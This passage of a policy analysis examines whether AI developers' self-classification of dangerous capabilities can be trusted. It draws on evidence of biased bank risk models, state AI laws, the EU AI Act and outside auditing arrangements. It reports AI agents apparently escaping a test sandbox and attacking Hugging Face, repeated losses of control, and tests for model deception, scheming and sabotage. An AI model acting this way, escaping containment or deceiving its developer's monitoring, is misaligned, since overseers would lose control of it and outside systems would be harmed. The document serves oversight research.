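It is too early to say how well the system works. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, and the suspension of funding continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, which leaves a large gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* had already noted that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all such work.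 Purely computational research is also mostly exempt, even if somebody uses a model to design a new germ, but the policy applies if they then propose to make it.

The government can't threaten to withdraw a grant from AI developers, since they pay for their own research. Biologists also classify an experiment before doing it, from a plan that a reviewer can read in an afternoon. An AI developer can describe a training run in advance but often can't predict which abilities the model will have. The nearest equivalent of a negative statement in AI is a rule-out, the developer's conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A rule-out is much harder to audit than a research plan.

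### Banks that rate their own loans

Banks provide by far the best evidence, because economists have measured the bias. Regulators require a bank to finance part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to pay. Under the Basel II rules of 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital they needed. A lower estimate reduces the capital required, which usually raises shareholders' returns.

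Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the probability that the borrower will default, so their estimates should be similar. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares these estimates using confidential American records on 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan and quarter, it measures a bank's estimate against the median of the banks that reported one.

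Some banks consistently estimated lower probabilities of default than others, with average estimates ranging from 25 per cent below the median to 69 per cent above it. That range alone could reflect honest differences in method, but the banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to report lower ones. On average, a bank's estimated probability of default was 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point its main capital ratio was lower. Across whole portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital were about one percentage point lower than those from banks with plenty. A smaller reduction, from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, would cut the capital needed for a typical loan by about a sixth.

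Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time to test whether banks with little capital are just bolder and sincerely see less risk. They found that a bank's estimates still tended to be lower when its capital was lower. The pattern was stronger for large loans, which affect the total most, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, as if the banks had set those rates using information they left out of their reports.

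Incentives explain only some of the disagreement between banks. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues also trace it to differences in credit models and in access to private information. Plosser and Santos's method measures each bank against the others, so if all 15 banks had been equally optimistic, they would have looked unbiased.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) avoids this problem by checking the estimates against whether borrowers later defaulted. It examines 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. The banks moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, the same bank estimated default probabilities for two groups of loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement for only one group.

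In every year from 2008 to 2012, borrowers whose estimated default risk affected banks' capital requirements defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. For the other borrowers, the banks' predictions were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had both kinds of loan from different banks. For the same company in the same year, the estimated risk was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it affected capital requirements. Interest rates on those loans were, if anything, higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

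The errors were largest among the loans that the banks rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimated default rate saves the most capital. The table compares how much capital a bank needed for every €100 of unsecured lending based on its own estimates and based on the actual default rates.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual rate compared with the estimate | Capital needed on the bank's estimate | Capital needed on the actual rate |
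|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more than the rules required for these loans. About €24 billion of the shortfall was in the group they had rated safest.

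When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimated default risk did not fall significantly, so the banks do not seem to have crudely rewritten their figures. The problem was worse among loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had become less keen to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, so approved models received more favourable inputs. They say explicitly that their paper is not about outright fraud. The models for loans under the new approach were even slightly better at telling which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers in roughly the right order but underestimated the level of risk, which determined how much capital the bank needed.

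### What measured bias under supervision implies

The German banks worked under much closer supervision than AI developers do. Supervisors examined each model before it could affect capital requirements, the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years, and the bank had to check it every year against real defaults. The risk estimates were still too low. This does not by itself show that AI developers, with weaker supervision, underestimate danger by even more.

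The studies don't support a claim that strong. The same German banks made reasonable predictions when nothing depended on them, so the bias came from making the answer costly to the bank, and weak supervision only makes it easier to sustain. The comparison with banks is therefore most worrying where a threshold would force a long pause, as some of Anthropic's once would have.

The size of the bias at banks can't be assumed to apply to AI developers either. A bank estimates a number for each of thousands of loans and can gain a little on each one. A developer makes a few decisions a year, mostly between two classes, and each one puts its reputation at stake. Its staff may also fear the harm a model could do, regardless of the effect on the company. That motive seems less likely for someone rating an ordinary business loan.

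Professional staff, using approved methods and without obvious dishonesty, produced estimates that favoured their employer, most strongly where the employer had the most to gain. Someone relying on AI developers' classifications should expect similar errors wherever declaring a dangerous capability would hurt the developer, and should look hardest at companies that are short of money or falling behind. The size of these errors is unknown, and AI has no equivalent of the default records that would reveal it.

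### Features that separate better regimes from worse ones

Four features seem to matter across these fields. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove that any one feature caused a good or bad result, but it is fairly clear how each could have done so.

| Regime | Later outcome that outsiders can observe | Several parties rate the same thing | Right to inspect | Penalty compared with the gain |
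|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rarely, as after an accident | No | None | Uncertain, and subject to a veto |
| Chemical weapons | Sometimes | Inspectors check declarations | Yes | Up to other governments |
| Export control | Often | Sometimes, when rivals sell similar goods | Yes | Can exceed the profit |
| Biology research before 2026 | Rarely | No | Limited | Loss of funding, seldom tested |
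| Bank models | Yes, within a year or so | Yes, on shared loans | Yes | No set penalty for a poor model |

A judgement can be checked against an outcome that everybody can see later. Loan defaults are good for checking banks' risk estimates because there are thousands of them and they happen soon. A catastrophe would also test a judgement about a dangerous germ or model, but nobody wants to test it that way, and the absence of a catastrophe proves little. Even with good data, somebody has to compare the judgements with the outcomes and act on the results. German banks underestimated defaults for five years in a row while a central bank's database held the records that showed it.

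When several parties rate the same thing, comparing their ratings can reveal a bias before any outcome is known. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparison might change what banks report, because a bank that expects to be compared has a reason to report what it thinks the others will. The ratings would then agree without becoming more accurate, so each party needs to commit to its rating before it sees the others.

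A right to inspect matters most when the outcome is hidden and only one party does the rating, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors also need something definite to compare with what they find. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they can use declarations of named substances and amounts. A purpose-based criterion alone would have given them much less to check against.

Plosser and Santos suggest that penalties for banks' misreporting should grow with the gain and with the difficulty of detection, the same condition as in the simple model of a developer's incentives. The American banks faced no specified penalty for a poor model, so a low estimate was sure to save them money, and the worst consequence was an instruction to improve. Fining every estimate that turned out too low would be unfair, because honest forecasts are often wrong. A regulator could instead penalise a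 pattern of low estimates across many forecasts. This is practical for a bank with thousands of loans but much harder for a developer that releases a handful of models a year.

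## Laws that rely on the developer's own classification

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether a model has crossed one. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own rules, but has little power to act if those rules are lenient. American AI developers don't need approval for their thresholds, whereas a bank in Germany needed a supervisor's approval before its own risk estimates could affect how much capital it held.

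Lawmakers chose this design partly because the frameworks already existed. California's legislature found that publishing a framework had become an industry best practice, but that some developers still reported too little. Gallagher adds that, politically, nobody could have passed a law without working with the industry's existing approach.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

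SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of model weights and the risks from using models internally. The law does not specify where a threshold should be, which tests to run or what safeguards should follow.

The thresholds must concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or another serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Read literally, this excludes cyberattacks in which a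 criminal directs the model step by step, although developers' own cybersecurity thresholds are partly about such attacks.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part, which it can do in a system card. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

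Developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation. These protections could matter a great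 deal for classifications, because these employees often see the test results.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for fines, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. But the law does not require an audit or give any state body the right to test a model.

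SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, which determine who the law covers. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company falls within those definitions. The law has no similar instruction for capability thresholds.

### What counts as an incident

Developers also decide whether an incident counts as a "critical safety incident" under the law. If it does, they must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

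SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if somebody dies or is injured. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack fell far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

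The remaining kind comes closer to describing the escape. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so a strict reader might argue that the exception doesn't apply and the escape qualified. But under SB 53 the developer, which usually has the only logs, is the first to decide whether its agents deceived it or merely got past its controls, and whether the risk increased materially.

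### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's definitions and duties, but with some differences. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act in 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition stops a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

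In New York, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A company that writes two vague sentences about its thresholds would therefore find it harder to claim compliance in New York. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system, and large developers will pay for it. They must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not the model's abilities. The office can make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it may be able to demand more precise frameworks later.

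Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on self-reported compliance. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

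| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who writes the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but a company that sets its thresholds very high could still pass every year.

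### A stronger regulator in Europe

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides, and it can also designate models below the cut-off. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered in Europe but not in California.

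Developers still make most of the judgements about danger. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act, each signatory defines its own levels of risk, decides how much risk is acceptable and assesses its own models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, illustrates how much companies have to supply. It contains sample text for an imaginary developer but leaves some sections as placeholders. However, signatories must give the Commission their frameworks and a report on each model, so the regulator sees more than the public does.

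Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to check the answers. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

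This is much closer to how supervisors treat banks. If the Commission evaluates a model that its developer has placed below a threshold, it can compare its own evidence with the developer's. But the Commission had held these powers for less than four months by the end of November, so it is too early to judge how readily it will use them, or whether its testers can elicit as much from a model as the developer's staff can.

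### Why binding promises get shorter

When a law binds a company to its own safety framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer makes 20 specific promises, such as running a laboratory trial before each release, and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each promise in a given year. It should expect to break one a year, and could be fined for it. A second developer that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" will probably never break its framework or face a fine, even if its testing is much worse.

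The possible $1 million fine would hardly influence a company of this size. But a finding that it broke a safety law would certainly embarrass it and could help people who sue it later, so its lawyers have good reason to remove any promise the law does not require.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the detailed commitments, as a voluntary policy that the law doesn't enforce. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher also argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

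Anthropic explained that its voluntary policy describes what it believes best practice should be, even where this exceeds or differs from the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and is used to comply with other regulations as well as SB 53. If every ambition in the voluntary policy became legally enforceable, Anthropic would probably publish fewer of them, and outsiders would learn less about its plans. But this does not explain why none of the firmer safeguards could also go in the binding compliance framework.

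Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensifies. This is true only of commitments in the framework the law requires, and a company may weaken even that framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy and gave its reasons. SB 53 would have required roughly the same disclosure if the promise had been in the legally required framework.

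SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. California could therefore sue Anthropic for falsely telling the public that it was following its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but there would be no false claim to sue over if Anthropic admitted that it wasn't following the policy.

OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the older *Preparedness Framework*. The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the wording of the older document. A future critic may first have to establish which of the two is legally binding.

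Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developers write the standards. In American financial reporting, an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, sets the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and companies can't choose easier ones. An AI equivalent would remove developers' incentive to write standards with little content. The body would need to know enough about frontier models to set thresholds and be able to revise them every few months, which would be hard for a new institution.

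### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

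California Attorney General Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

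Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80-plus incidents are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have counted differently for different purposes. The gap would be most damaging if OpenAI had implied that there were only 27.

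Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

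The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI organisations for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, this would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it counted a million misled customers instead, the total would be $5 billion.

### Statements and judgements

Bonta has not presented the case as a test of SB 53. The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance provision on its title page, and its opening account neither mentions SB 53 nor disputes how OpenAI classified any model. SB 53 could still matter because a breach of another statute can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 also expressly leaves other legal remedies in place. Bonta further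 accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 makes such a failure punishable if those policies are part of the company's published framework.

Bonta's argument is stronger if OpenAI understood the danger, and it doesn't require showing that OpenAI classified a model too leniently. He cites the company's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it understood. A company that honestly put its model in a high class could therefore have that classification used against it in a case like this.

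A court can decide whether OpenAI monitored its tests much more easily than whether a model had crossed a threshold. Monitoring leaves records, so a judge can compare a promise of constant oversight with logs showing that agents were loose for days. But a statement such as "this model does not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons" is partly a judgement. A company with results as inconclusive as those of the 2025 laboratory trial could reasonably and sincerely deny that its model gives meaningful help, and SB 53 would then protect the statement.

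The exception covers only statements that are reasonable as well as sincere, so a company can't escape liability by honestly believing something absurd. It would also risk liability if its staff had written in an internal report that the model was over the threshold while the system card put it below. But to win on such grounds, the state has to obtain the report, and it cited OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as one of its reasons for suing.

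A developer can also reduce its exposure by being less specific. An investigator can check a claim that the developer tested a model for six weeks with 40 experts, but has much less to disprove if the developer says only that it tested the model "extensively". SB 53 limits this tactic by requiring summaries of the assessments and results, but it doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs.

Outside groups are trying the same route as Bonta. Public Citizen and three other organisations have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, so the groups are asking for court orders under the broader Unfair Competition Law. A judge could in principle use such an order to impose safety practices that the legislature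 had left to the companies.

### The case for trusting first

The best defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that lawmakers who write detailed rules now may entrench bad ones, while those who wait for better evidence may act too late to prevent harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and requires them to disclose the results, while public bodies verify their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for the state before the law passed.

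This is a good argument against fixing thresholds in a statute. If California had written OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical into law, it would now have to amend the law to settle how many systems count as "many". Publication has also been useful. Critics could dispute the GPT-5.3-Codex decision only because OpenAI had published its framework and its reasoning.

However, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries written by the companies and has no right to test the models itself. The law was supposed to produce the kind of evidence that the attack on Hugging Face provided, yet it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and write that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information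 about serious incidents.

Since working on the report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI. The report discusses all three organizations and discloses the moves. Gallagher notes that Ball had already argued that SB 53 might be stronger for not being prescriptive, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

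### Federal promises

The federal government has not created a similar legal duty. An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells officials to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", so companies won't make that classification themselves, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration*. But developers can choose whether to give the government access to those models before release, and the public won't see how officials decide. The White House has also asked Congress to override state AI laws, Gallagher reports. If Congress agreed, SB 53 could lose its force, since it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

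On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. California and New York law don't require an auditor, and Illinois law won't until 2028. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, though NDTV Profit quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding". However, a state could sue a company for deception, as California has sued OpenAI, if the company falsely tells the public that it is following the accord.

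## What outsiders can check

The checks available in late 2026 each covered part of a classification, but none covered the evidence, the judgement and the consequence together. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and six companies signed the White House accord, in which they promised to use an external auditor.

| Outside check | Evidence | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a system card | What the company publishes | The reasons it gives | The safeguards it describes |
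| Testing the public model | Abilities that the safeguards don't block | No | Some safeguards, if the company permits the test |
| Testing with early or special access | New results from the outsiders' own tests | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Government institutes | The same, with national-security expertise | Not in public | Often |
| Employees who speak out | What they have seen | What they have seen | What they have seen |
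| Incidents | Abilities that a model has shown | Indirectly | Safeguards that failed |
| Embedded assessors | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Full audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The evidence

Outsiders can interpret only some of the scores in system cards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biology tests that companies report. Automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. According to Epoch AI, these were the only results that readers could clearly interpret, because they could usually look at sample questions. Companies published too little about the other tests for anyone to tell what a good score meant. Yet those tests, such as having experts question the model, tend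 to be closer to what an attacker would do.

Anyone with an account can try to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a refusal or a filter may have caused the failure.

Testers with early access can get round this problem if the company gives them a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has let outside groups test models before release since GPT-4. Before GPT-5's release, outside groups used their own methods to test the model's autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such tests as a "supplement" to the company's evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI decides how much the outside evidence should count.

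Much of this testing also isn't about the thresholds. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. OpenAI has no separate High or Critical threshold for any of these, though signs of deception would make the model's other scores less trustworthy.

### Outside results beside the company's label

OpenAI labeled GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution because it was unsure how capable the model was. The model failed a test by the security company Irregular, but one low score could not remove that doubt, so the result neither confirmed nor contradicted the label.

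Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders, concludes from the published evidence that the model was probably below the threshold.

The reviewers were much less satisfied with how Anthropic reached its conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on experts' opinions of the model's answers. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, human participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. Price is a crude way to compare a person with a model, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic failed to elicit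 the model's full capability. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing how the model's score changed as its token budget grew.

Anthropic disclosed no outside review of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons, though it had given outside groups a near-final version to review for other dangers, such as autonomy. The people who agreed with its classification had therefore seen only what it chose to publish, and they would probably have agreed even if it had left out an unfavourable result.

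### The judgement

METR has come closest to checking a developer's reasoning using the developer's own evidence. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. One of the documents was a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such a review is especially useful to an outsider because it shows where the company's own staff doubted its argument.

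In early 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted text (METR, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model's misbehaviour substantially enabling a catastrophe. But it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and recommended a closer look at whether the model could detect when it was being tested.

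That review assessed how dangerous the model was, not whether it had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic discusses its thresholds in its Risk Reports, and METR has also reviewed part of one. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages that it had removed from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence, so that readers would know which ones they had to take on trust.

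These reviews fit the definition of external verification fairly well, but they usually come too late to affect a release. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report is dated 12 March, a month after the report's first version. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### The consequence

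Government institutes have done some of the best outside work on safeguards. Under agreements with Anthropic, the American and British institutes tested several versions of the tools it uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that their key findings helped the company improve those tools. The British institute also developed a method for getting past one of GPT-5.3-Codex's main safeguards. Tests like these can show that a safeguard is too weak for a model in a given class, but they don't establish whether the model is in the right class.

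Incidents can reveal more, though they can also do much more harm. The attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders evidence about what OpenAI's models could do and how well the company contained them, but investigators still needed the company's records to find out what had happened. OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after further visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers.

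### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know how far to trust an outside review. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly report on the properties of one system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company.

AAL-1 is the highest level the industry had reached by January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. An auditor at this level might test a model and conclude that it seems unable to write exploits, while assuming that the company supplied the version it planned to release.

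AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. They could then draw conclusions about how the company tests and classifies its models in general, as well as about a single result.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would accept even fewer of the company's assertions without checking them. At AAL-4, they could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company, which would presumably include secretly giving them a weaker model than the one it planned to sell.

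At every level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state what each conclusion assumes and to withdraw it automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Companies change their models and the surrounding software so often that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within weeks. For a classification, this could mean that a new scaffold or further training suspends the auditor's approval until someone reviews the model again.

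Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to this proposal, and all three organizations do this kind of work and could benefit if it grew. The levels are still useful, partly because they discourage evaluators from implying more confidence than their access allows.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until late 2026, most outside evaluators worked remotely or visited briefly. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors".

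| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; approved staff and agreed models only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
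| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of partly trained models. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the access it has been given. This is much more than a tester gets by sending prompts to a finished model.

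Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will write two reports and identify any questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. For example, if an engineer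 told Apollo that the company had ignored an alarming test, and Apollo had neither an attestation nor its own proof, it could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited the report.

OpenAI can also withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest names. If an employee outside the approved group contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

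As announced, none of the four agreements has an assessor decide whether a model is High or Critical. OpenAI says the first phase focuses on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". thezvi objects that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

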